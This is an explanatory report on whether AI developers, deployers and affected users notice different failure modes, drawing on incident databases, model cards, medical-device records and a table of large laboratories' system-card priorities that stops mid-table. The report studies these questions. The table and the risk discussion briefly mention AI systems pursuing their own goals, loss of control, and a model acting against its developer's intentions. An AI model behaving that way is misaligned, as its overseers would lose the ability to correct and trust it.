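# Do AI Developers, Deployers and Affected Users Identify Different Failure Modes?

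## The three groups and how a failure comes to be recorded

Several companies usually work on an artificial intelligence system before it reaches anyone it can harm. One trains a model, the program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Another builds the model into a product or runs the product in its own business. Other people then use the product or are affected by its decisions.

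Each group leaves a different kind of record. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model, its tests and its known limits; large laboratories call their longer versions system cards. Developers also organise red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave badly, and bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for finding faults within a published scope. Deployers answer surveys and keep complaint files. Users complain, post screenshots and occasionally send a flaw report, a structured account of a fault, to somebody who can fix it. Volunteers and public bodies maintain incident databases, which are public collections of events taken mostly from the news.

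These records clearly differ, but it is harder to show that the groups notice different things, because a failure can be lost at several stages between happening and being recorded.

### Who the groups are

A developer is an organisation or person that trains or releases an AI model. A deployer builds a product on someone else's model, or runs such a product in its own work. A user interacts with the system directly. An affected person is anyone the system affects, whether or not they use it, such as a job applicant whose CV a program ranks or the target of a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording). Users and affected people make up the third group, though they do not always notice the same failures.

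One company can hold several of these roles. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the application. In other cases, different companies hold the roles. Mistral developed Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosts it on its own servers for other companies to build on. The line between developer and deployer can also be unclear. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another actor's model, for instance by training it further on medical text. A firm that does this and then sells the result to hospitals is the developer of its changes and a deployer of the product.

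The EU AI Act divides these groups differently. Under *Article 3*, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. That covers both the laboratory that trained the model and the company that builds a product with it, so a count of "providers" can mix two groups with very different views of a failure. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A self-employed translator who works with a chatbot would seem to qualify, although this report classes that translator as a user. The act mentions "affected persons" in its definition of AI literacy but never defines the term.

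### One failure from three places

In an invented example, a furniture shop runs a customer-service assistant on its website, built on another company's model. A customer asks how long she has to return a sofa. The shop allows 30 days, but the assistant tells her 60, citing a "comfort guarantee" that the shop has never offered. Its tone is the same as when it answers correctly. She sends the sofa back on day 45, and the shop refuses to refund the 400 euros, half of which came from her flatmate, who never spoke to the assistant.

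The *harm* is damage that has already happened to people or their interests, in this case the lost money. The *risk* is the chance and size of a harm that has not happened yet. If the assistant invents a rule in one conversation out of 500, and one invented rule in ten costs somebody 400 euros, the expected loss is 8 cents per conversation, or 16,000 euros over 200,000 conversations. The *incident* is what happened to this particular customer. An event also counts as an incident if it nearly caused harm, as when a clerk spots the false promise before the customer relies on it.

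A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which things go wrong, which in the sofa case is the invention of a rule. The phrase comes from safety engineering, where analysts list what each part of a system is supposed to do, then the ways it can go wrong, then the effects and causes. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) widens the term to cover the people and institutions around the machine as well as the machine itself. The wider meaning matters when comparing groups. The developer would probably file the sofa case under hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements that sound right. The shop might file it under an out-of-date policy page, or a missing check before answers go out. The customer would say that the shop broke its word. All three would be right, but someone counting labels would find three failure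 modes in one event. A broad label such as "misinformation" can have the opposite effect, hiding that two groups have seen quite different things.

### What each group can observe

Developers know most about the model. They have the training data and test results, and they can examine the model's inner workings. If they also host it, they have usage logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies search this traffic in layers: fast automatic filters screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower filters check whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of pooled logs look for patterns that both missed. This works for content that breaks a policy, but "you have 60 days to return your sofa" doesn't break any of the developer's policies. It is false only under the shop's rules, which the developer will see only if the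 shop included them in its instructions to the model. Business customers also expect confidentiality from whoever hosts the model, which limits how closely a developer can look.

For some models there are no logs to search. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can download and run it. Stein and colleagues note that a cloud company that hosts such a model still receives usage data. If people run it on their own machines, the data is spread across many small hosts and nobody can easily collect it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant in workshops at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology who called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The paper draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers.

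The deployer can see the whole product. The furniture shop knows what it told the model to do, which documents the assistant consults, what the real returns policy is and which refunds its clerks have refused. Only the shop can compare the chat log with the complaint. But it lacks knowledge of the underlying model. Williams and colleagues warn that downstream developers may have too little access or information to identify the risks of their own changes, while the original developer cannot predict every change that others will make. The shop also cannot easily find out whether the same model is inventing rules for other shops. Some deployers do not even know which AI systems their employees use at work, because employees take certain questions to their personal AI accounts, as Rao and colleagues report.

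Automatic monitoring does not catch every failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, which engineers build monitors to detect. Monitors are unlikely to do better at detecting false promises made by an AI system.

Users see the output and its consequences. The customer knows that she relied on the answer and lost money as a result, but neither company knows unless she tells them. She cannot see the assistant's instructions or whether it told anyone else the same thing. An affected person who is not a user often has less information, perhaps only a rejection letter with no sign that a program was involved. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some harms with diffuse effects may be invisible to developers and deployers, so detection depends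 entirely on reports from the people affected. They are right that developers and deployers may miss these harms, but the people affected may miss them too. If a hiring program marks down one group of applicants by a few points each, no single applicant can notice. Detecting the pattern requires comparing many cases, which none of the three groups normally does.

### The six filters

Seeing a failure is only the first step in getting it into a public record. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters that an event must pass through in order. The paper does not specify where each group drops out, but the sofa case and the evidence on monitoring suggest where this happens.

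*Detection* requires that the harm occurs and that someone could detect it. Developers often fail at this step, for the reasons above. Users can fail too, and they are more likely to miss some errors than others. The customer who heard "60 days" learned this was wrong when the shop refused her. If the assistant had invented a stricter rule, such as 7 days, she would have kept the sofa and no one would have discovered the error.

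*Attribution* requires someone to recognise the harm as an AI failure. Affected people are the least able to do this. The customer may assume that a careless employee typed the answer. The shop can also misattribute the harm if its staff log the complaint as "customer misread policy".

*Recording* requires someone to create a record and the record to survive. Customers close the chat window, and companies delete logs, sometimes for good privacy reasons. Sidhu and colleagues doubt that existing memory systems for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, keep enough information for an investigator to trace what happened.

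*Disclosure and reporting* requires that the record reaches someone who reports it. Developers and deployers tend not to report failures, even when they know what went wrong. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that without laws and reporting standards, developers and deployers have little incentive to admit problems that could lose them money, damage their reputation or lead to a lawsuit. The shop pays the 400 euros and apologises, and the matter goes no further than its complaint file. Users have other reasons for not reporting. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people stay silent when reporting is too much trouble or when they do not know that they can report. Even specialists at the workshops were unsure where to report problems: "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional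 security vulnerabilities?"

Legal duties have so far done little to change this. According to the law firm Freshfields, *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and the duty passes to the deployer if it cannot reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours. But the EU has postponed its framework for high-risk systems to 2027 or 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Mengesha and colleagues add that the European authorities have no mandate to pool or publish the reports they receive, and that California's law on the most advanced models does not require public disclosure either. A company could therefore comply fully without adding anything to the public record.

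*Capture* requires that a database picks up the report. The main databases depend heavily on news, so they rarely include complaints to the shop or a consumer office. The reports most often lost at this stage are those from users and affected people whom no journalist calls. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture dramatic, novel harms to vocal English-speaking individuals. As an example of a harm likely to be missed, they describe a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, and that its owner eventually replaces before anyone has named the pattern.

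The last filter, *scope*, is whether the report fits the database's definition of an incident, and definitions vary a good deal. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A case about a 400-euro sofa is very unlikely to qualify. Li and colleagues note that two of the main databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years seldom appear in them.

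Mengesha and colleagues hold that the biases at these stages multiply. In a hypothetical case, one type of failure has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters and another has a 50% chance. The first would reach the database about 26% of the time and the second less than 2% of the time. The first would therefore look about seventeen times as common, even if both happened equally often.

### What a blind spot can mean

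A blind spot is a type of failure that a group reports much less often than we would expect from other evidence. The comparison is essential, because a group that doesn't report a failure may never have encountered it. A blind spot can have three causes.

- The group did not notice, which covers losses at detection and attribution. The test is to put the failure in front of people and see whether they spot it.
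- The group noticed and did not report. Here the test is to compare what it knows privately, from internal logs or confidential interviews, with what it has made public.
- The group reported through a channel that did not accept the report, or had no channel that would. One can often establish this just by reading the rules of the bug bounty or the database.

The explanations call for different remedies as well as different tests. Training customers to recognise hallucinations does not stop a shop from settling complaints quietly, and a developer with no logs would still lack the records to meet a legal duty to report. Much writing on what developers "miss" relies on a topic being absent from their documents, but we cannot determine from that absence alone which explanation is correct.

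Numbers need similar caution, because a failure's share of reports does not show how often it occurs. Mengesha and colleagues write that raw counts combine how readily people report, how often harm occurs per use, and exposure, meaning how much opportunity there was for harm. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant holds 200,000 conversations in a month. It invents a rule in 400 of them; 40 customers lose money and 20 complain. It also insults 100 customers, of whom 60 complain. Insults then make up three quarters of the complaints, though invented rules are four times as common. If the number of conversations doubles the next month and nothing else changes, complaints double too, even though the assistant is no worse. The shop can work this out because it knows how many conversations took place, but Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm, figures on use either do not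 exist or are not public.

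## What incident databases record and whom they show being harmed

Company logs are private, so researchers who want to know how AI systems fail in practice usually start with three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three consist mainly of news stories, so developers, deployers and users usually appear only if a journalist took an interest, and then as the journalist described them.

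### How the three databases collect entries

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and human editors check it and group reports about the same event into one incident. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, and an unknown number of anonymous people had sent the other 934. Most contributors submit articles about failures that they happen to come across, rather than searching systematically. A few use keyword alerts or translation software to find more.

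Seven submitters accounted for 70% of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. One of the seven was "Anonymous" and another was the AIAAIC repository. The most active person had submitted 23% alone. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, add that the top submitters are current or former editors of the database. The topics these few people follow can affect the counts. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings, and Richards and colleagues warn that this cluster may exist because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

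Editors reliably fill in a few core fields for each incident, such as the date, the deployer, the system and the parties harmed or nearly harmed. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that the type of harm, the sector and the technical cause are optional, and that most entries lack them.

The AIAAIC repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It held 905 incidents in May 2024, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 1,478 of its entries. Its scope is wider because it accepts controversies as well as harms. Agarwal and Nene note that one entry, on OpenAI's use of YouTube videos to train a model, would count as an incident under some definitions but not others. AIAAIC records the country, the sector and the purpose of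 the system, which the AI Incident Database does not, but it has less detail on which groups were harmed. The two have only six fields in common, so anyone who merges them has to redo much of the classification.

The OECD monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. A news-intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort these into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, far more than in the other two databases. Some of these entries are duplicates, because the software groups articles only within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story published a week later can become a second incident. Others come from articles about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from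 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and trend stories.

### The journalist as witness

None of the core fields in the AI Incident Database records who first noticed the failure, so an entry looks much the same whether the story began with a customer's complaint, an employee's leak or an academic's test. AIAAIC has a field for what triggered the media coverage, but the person who prompts a news story is not always the person who saw the fault. The databases therefore show which failures reached the press and whom they harmed, but not directly whether developers, deployers or users are better at spotting a given failure.

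Most of this press coverage is American and British. Agarwal and Nene found that the Guardian was the largest source for the AI Incident Database, with 143 reports, followed by the Verge with 95 and the New York Times with 94. In AIAAIC, 46.9% of incidents came from the United States, against 5.9% from China and 2.3% from India. India, with more than a billion people, is unlikely to have only a twentieth as many AI failures as the United States. Richards and colleagues describe the reports in the AI Incident Database as almost exclusively English.

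Well-known companies also appear often. Richards and colleagues listed 16 large technology firms and found at least one of them, as developer or deployer, in 35% of the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025. These firms have enormous numbers of users, so they would produce many incidents even if their products were unusually safe. Journalists can also sell a story about Tesla more easily than one about a supplier of payroll software, and the data don't show how much each factor contributes.

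The number of articles under an incident also doesn't measure how much attention the incident received. The count ranges from 1 to 58, and often a single person has submitted most of the articles. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues about stopping when new articles added nothing or time ran out.

### Failures of generative AI and the people they harm

Li and colleagues used the two human-edited databases to study generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They left out the OECD monitor because software selects its entries. They picked out by hand all 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. Two of the researchers then coded each incident for up to two kinds of harm, up to two harmed groups, and as many failure modes as applied. They practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement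 by discussion.

The 14 failure modes they found fall into four classes, based on the stage at which things went wrong. The shares below are their counts divided by 499.

| Class of failure | Incidents | Share | Most frequent failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | 22.4% | Problematic collection or use of data (86); poor training data (25) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 23.6% | Hallucination (56); failure to follow the norms of the context (36) |
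| Release | 9 | 1.8% | A plausible use that the developer did not anticipate (6) |
| Use | 301 | 60.3% | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an incident can belong to several classes. For example, when a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot invented, Li and colleagues record both a hallucination and an improper use, since the lawyer should have checked the cases. They argue that the harm would not have happened without both.

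Malicious use accounts for 39.7% of the incidents, and most of these involve deepfakes, such as cloned voices used to defraud companies, invented speeches by politicians, and pornographic images made without the consent of the people shown. The system does what its user wants in these cases, so the user has no reason to complain, and the developer may be unable to see what happened. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind the pornographic images, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, so the developer may have had no logs to search. Often only the person pictured has both the knowledge and the motive to report the image, and she may not find out about it for months.

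This helps explain the paper's main finding about victims, that most incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system. Li and colleagues' bar chart, which gives no exact figures, shows that individuals other than the user were harmed most often, followed by society as a whole and then individual users. Harms to autonomy, mainly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness, were the most common kind, and in all but one case they affected people or organisations other than the user.

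Among people who did interact with a system, hallucination was the failure most often associated with harm, appearing in 56 incidents, or 11.2% of the total. It was common in systems that produce text, while malicious use was the leading failure for images, video and audio. A developer who tests only whether a model's answers are true and inoffensive is therefore mostly protecting the model's users. Li and colleagues conclude that protecting everyone else also requires evaluating how people use the model.

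The 60% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of all generative AI failures that arise from use. Li and colleagues expect the press to over-report deepfakes, which are sensational and easy to understand, and to under-report faults in data or safety features, which companies find in private and seldom have to disclose. They also suspect that many people hide their use of AI at work or in their studies, which would lower the count of failures from use. When a report did not say whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, they treated a chatbot's advice as wrong when it persuaded a woman to have her dog put down.

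The victims differ in studies that include older kinds of AI. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incident reports across all types of AI, in which the vast majority of incidents harmed the person using the system and most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difference between generative and traditional AI. That probably explains part of it, but the choice of categories also matters. Richards and colleagues, who also looked at all types of AI, found that 39% of incidents harmed members of the public doing unavoidable activities such as walking down the street or voting, 35% harmed users, and 34% harmed vulnerable people, with a good deal of overlap. They count as users both Tesla drivers and people whose social media feeds showed them false news, although people scrolling through a feed might not describe that as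 using an AI system.

Richards and colleagues also distinguish participants, people who run into an AI system while doing something else, such as applying for a job. The developer was a company other than the deployer in 25% of the incidents that harmed participants, and could not be identified in 32%. An applicant who suspects that software rejected her may be able to complain only to the employer that chose it.

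### Who responds after an incident

The founders of the AI Incident Database modeled it on aviation, where investigators publish what went wrong so that the whole industry can learn from it. Since 2023 the editors have tagged news reports that contain a response to an incident, hoping to collect explanations from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports with this tag, which covered 48 incidents. Only five were official public statements by a developer or deployer, and no company appeared to have submitted a response directly to the database.

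One of the five was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another was an incident report by the maker of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn and improve, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in the statements about what the companies had learnt or would do differently.

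Other companies responded only when a journalist or regulator asked, and often blamed somebody else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by invented authors, its publisher, a deployer, blamed a supplier, which it said had provided the articles and given assurances that humans wrote them. When a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson attributed the failure to the deployment, pointing out that customers could adjust the program. In these cases two groups named different failure modes for the same event, but each company had an obvious interest in its own version, and a newspaper quote does not show what its engineers believed.

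The remaining responses came from people who had been harmed or who took up their cause. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates, the editors tagged 21 reports of responses, which covered letters from parents, action by the school and the police, and new bills in the state legislature and in Congress. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer is known make up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which one company was both developer and deployer make up 45% of all incidents but 33% of those with a response. Richards and colleagues suggest that having no one to hold responsible may itself provoke a public reaction. The figures are at most weak evidence for this, because they rest on only 48 incidents with a response and the editors applied the tag to parents and politicians as well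 as to companies.

Richards and colleagues found no response from large technology companies in cases where another business had built a product on their language models. This gap is directly relevant to businesses like the furniture shop.

Popchanovska and colleagues' study was much broader. They took one news article for each of 9,705 entries in the three databases and had a language model list every action the article reported anyone taking after the incident. The model found at least one action in about 6,900 entries, and the researchers had it sort the actions into 32 types. Depending on the database, legal or regulatory action appeared in 34% to 45% of the entries they classified, an investigation of the incident in 30% to 43%, and restrictions on the system or its use in 20% to 25%. Explicit denial or refusal to act appeared in only 3% to 4%.

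The two studies counted different things, so these figures do not necessarily contradict the count of five official statements out of 163. Popchanovska and colleagues included lawsuits, regulators' orders and plans that a company had only announced. They also gave the model only the names of the 32 types, without definitions, so it could put a police inquiry in the same category as an engineer's search for the cause. A second language model checked a sample of the extracted statements and rated 87% as faithful to the article, with the errors concentrated in non-English articles.

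Popchanovska and colleagues state that press coverage distorts the picture of who responds to incidents. Lawsuits are public and get reported, while companies usually retrain models or tighten filters internally, leaving no public trace. They think denial is under-counted too, because a company that stays silent rarely produces an article. An entry with no reported response could therefore mean that the company never recognised the failure or that it fixed the fault quietly.

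### Reports on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm and malfunction involving medical devices in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, where the reporters have known roles. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must by law report certain events, while patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, the FDA had authorised 950 devices with AI or machine-learning functions by August 2024. MAUDE covers these along with all other medical devices.

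In principle, researchers could use MAUDE to compare what manufacturers, hospitals and patients say about the same product, which the news-based databases do not allow. But these groups report under different rules, so if manufacturers file most of the reports, that may only be because the law requires them to. A manufacturer's report can also begin with a call from a hospital that saw the fault, even though the entry carries the manufacturer's name. Researchers would have to trace each report back to whoever first reported the problem to learn what each group notices.

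Many events never reach a database. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons why problems with medical devices in general are poorly reported: staff do not connect the event with the device, do not know how to report it, or work where such reports are unusual. The first reason is likely to be especially important for AI that assists diagnosis. If a program fails to mark a tumour on a scan and the radiologist also misses it, the hospital may well record a human error.

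The standard scheme for classifying device problems, which *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* applies to reports in MAUDE, has 27 top-level categories. One covers all software, including AI systems, so a frozen screen and a wrong prediction can fall into the same category. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* also cautions that MAUDE contains incomplete and inaccurate descriptions and can't be used to determine how common any type of event is. Even so, legally required reporting supplies cases more regularly than the news does.

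### Slow harms and missing rates

The databases focus on single events and leave out harm that accumulates, which also affects who appears to be harmed. Li and colleagues mention the loss of critical thinking through over-reliance on AI, psychological addiction and isolation, all of which would fall largely on the people who use the systems most. The finding that generative AI chiefly harms people other than its users may therefore partly reflect which harms make the news. A fake video of a politician is easier to report than a student's gradual loss of the ability to write an essay unaided, because the video has a specific date and victim.

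The databases also cannot show how often a system fails, and using them to estimate failure rates can produce errors large enough to reverse a conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues found two US incidents involving chatbots and self-harm in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests and three were stories that combined many cases. Someone who looked only at the count would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

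For comparison, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many such conversations took place and how often the chatbot responded badly. They used OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, along with its figures on how often its models respond as they should, and assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar. By their estimate, people in the United States had roughly 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million (60%) of the 2024 conversations and 4 million (about 33%) of the 2025 conversations.

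The assumption about other companies is weak, particularly for character chatbots popular with teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues rate their own confidence as medium, and their simulation produced only a 59% probability that use was rising while the rate of harm was falling. Even so, these doubts are far too small to explain the gap between twelve incidents and 4 million conversations. The press had found a handful of deaths and lawsuits, mostly through families. The scale became known only because a developer searched its own traffic and chose to publish the result.

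## What developers write down, compared with recorded incidents

Developers rarely publish what they find in their logs, but the documents they publish about their models are the best public evidence of which failures they expect. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Pooja Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared nearly half a million model cards with researchers' lists of risks and with recorded incidents. They concluded that developers focus on technical faults, researchers focus on effects on society, and both neglect malicious use and misinformation. (Pooja Rao is not the Rao who wrote about the workshops at the US standards institute.)

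This conclusion is only partly right. People who upload models to a public website do write very little about malicious use, but large laboratories put certain kinds of malicious use at the front of their safety reports.

### From 461,181 model cards to 2,863 risks

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish an AI model. In July 2024 it hosted 765,973 models, of which 461,181 had a model card. Rao and colleagues searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, and found that 64,116 of them, or 14% of the cards, had such a section.

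About 85% of those sections described no risks. In 52,983 cards, the uploader had left the website's template unchanged, so the section contained only the prompt to fill in information about risks. Another 1,465 only pointed to a different card. The remaining 9,668, about 2% of all cards, described at least one risk.

The researchers then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rewrite every risk as a short phrase starting with a verb, such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". This produced 37,401 mentions, many of them copies. The researchers kept one card from each set with identical risk sections and used software to remove near-duplicates, which left 2,672 cards and 3,588 risks. One researcher merged risks with the same meaning by hand and a second checked the merges, leaving 2,863 risks in the final catalogue.

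The limitations listed in model cards vary widely in quality. Some would help anyone choosing a model. For example, one card lists difficulty with texts longer than 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words), and another lists "biases toward anime female characters". Others, such as "makes mistakes", apply to every model. Many cards include warnings against relying on the model for legal advice or urgent medical decisions.

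As the website grew, the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in an October 2022 collection to 14% in 2024, and the average section became shorter. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models were adapted from older ones by developers who reused the original text.

### Sorting three sources into the same categories

For the researchers' side of the comparison, the study used *The AI Risk Repository*. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled it by searching for papers and reports that propose a general classification of AI risks and copying out every risk named in them. The version that Rao and colleagues used contained 967 risks from 43 documents. By March 2026, the repository had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

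The repository divides risks into seven categories and 24 subcategories. No single document comes close to covering all 24, and the average document covers 8. Only 7% of the documents mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. The "researchers' view" is therefore a compilation of many partial views, a few of them from industry.

The third source was the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents in January 2025. Slattery's team had already sorted the researchers' risks into the seven categories by hand. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the category definitions and had it sort each of the developers' risks and each incident three times. They kept a category for an item only if GPT-4o assigned it at least twice.

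| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | 44% | about 40%, together with the next row | 27% |
| Failures and limits of the system itself | 37% | (see above) | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
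| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The 40% is the share of the researchers' risks left after subtracting the other five categories. The second row covers everything from software bugs to an AI that pursues its own goals, but nearly all the developers' entries in that row are about ordinary lack of capability or robustness.

Bias and system failures together account for 81% of what developers mention and 51% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that developers worry about real problems, which seems fair. Malicious use has the largest gap in the other direction, with a share of incidents more than five times its share of developers' mentions. Most of those incidents are frauds, scams and targeted manipulation, such as a deepfake video used to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars.

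### How much of the comparison holds

Copying makes the developers' column hard to interpret. If a popular model's card lists four biases and a thousand people adapt the model without changing the card, the copies add 4,000 mentions. Rao and colleagues say they compared all 37,401 mentions, including copies, because the same risk or harm can also appear several times in the other two sources. But they give the same figures, 44% for bias and 37% for system failures, for the catalogue of 2,863 unique risks. Either copying leaves the proportions unchanged, or the paper reports one set of figures for both counts. The low share of malicious use is less doubtful, since the paper also gives 4% when it compares the catalogue with its 2022 version.

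The wording of the cards probably inflates the share of risks that concern bias. Developers typically write about risks under a heading such as "Risks, Bias and Limitations", which names bias but not fraud. The share also depends on the categories. When the researchers sorted the same risks with a Google DeepMind scheme that has no category for system failures, the category for bias and toxicity grew to more than 62%, because it took in risks that fitted nowhere else.

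Errors by the language model are a smaller problem. GPT-4o's labels matched a human's for 84% of a sample of 50 risks from developers, and matched the existing human labels for 83% of the researchers' risks. In the second test, it labeled 32 risks as malicious use that the human coders had put in other categories, about 3% of the total. If it made this mistake equally often with incidents and never made the opposite one, the true share of malicious use would be 19% instead of 22%, still far above 4%.

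The AI Incident Database automatically sorted 988 incidents into the same categories and published the results, which allow a rough check. It put 29% under malicious use, 26% under system failures, 22% under bias, 11% under misinformation and 8% under privacy and security. The order differs from the table's, but malicious use is even more prominent. Both sortings are automatic, so they could share some errors.

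The evidence that developers neglect misinformation is much weaker. Misinformation makes up 10% of what they write down, compared with 13% of incidents in one sorting and 11% in the other, and a gap of one to three percentage points is too small to support the claim. The category's boundaries were also hard for GPT-4o to apply, since an invented court case is both false information and a failure of the system.

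News coverage could explain much more. Suppose malicious use made up only 4% of all AI failures, the same as its share of developers' mentions. Journalists would have to be about seven times as likely to report a case of malicious use as any other failure for its share of recorded incidents to reach 22%. That is quite possible, since Li and colleagues also expect the press to over-report deepfakes. The comparison therefore shows that developers seldom write about malicious use, which occurred in roughly 190 of the recorded incidents, but it can't show that they underestimate how common it is.

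For researchers, the same calculation removes the blind spot almost entirely. If journalists were only 1.4 times as likely to report malicious use as other incidents, a true share of 17% would appear as 22%. The 6% figure for misinformation has a different weakness, because Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk, such as a paper entirely about AI-generated misinformation. A category's share of the repository also depends on how finely the sources divide a subject. A report that lists five kinds of inequality adds five risks, while one that discusses misinformation at length under one heading adds one.

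The gap on socioeconomic harm, under 2% for developers and 18% for researchers, is too wide for any of these problems to explain, so the two groups must be writing about different things. Incident data cannot show which group is closer to the truth, because the database leaves out most harms that build up slowly.

#### Whose views the cards represent

Hugging Face includes models from large companies, but most of the 461,181 cards come from others who train or adapt models, including students and hobbyists. The collection leaves out the many commercial models that customers can use only through the developer's own service. "Developers" in this study therefore means people who publish models openly, most of whom have little money or staff for testing.

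Their models also differ from those behind the incidents. Language models make up 62% of the collection, whereas Li and colleagues found that malicious use of generative AI mainly involves images, video and audio. Developers of image, video and audio generators may well write about misuse more often. Models that accept several types of input account for about 2% of the catalogue but 14% of its entries on malicious use. Rao and colleagues did not compare the cards of image generators with incidents involving generated images, which would have been a fairer test.

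Between the 2022 and 2024 versions of the catalogue, the share of malicious use rose fourfold and the share of privacy and security rose sixfold, both from very low levels. Both shares may be higher still in cards written since July 2024, particularly now that many models act as agents with access to files and accounts.

Even where the gap is real, uploaders may have known of risks that they did not list. A model card is an odd place to warn about fraud, because its readers want to use the model, and a catalogue entry such as "outputs realistic faces" would appeal to a fraudster. But a company building a product on the model needs the same information to add safeguards, and that entry is too vague to help it.

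### What large laboratories put first

Large laboratories release far fewer models and write much longer documents about them. Four examples are xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. The table lists the dangers each company raises at the start of its document. These are the companies' priorities, not complete lists of their tests.

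| Document | Dangers raised at the start |
|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Malicious use; loss of control; abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to cyberattacks and to harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Dangers covered by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, including the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions |
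| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Harmful uses of the model's knowledge of biology and cybersecurity |
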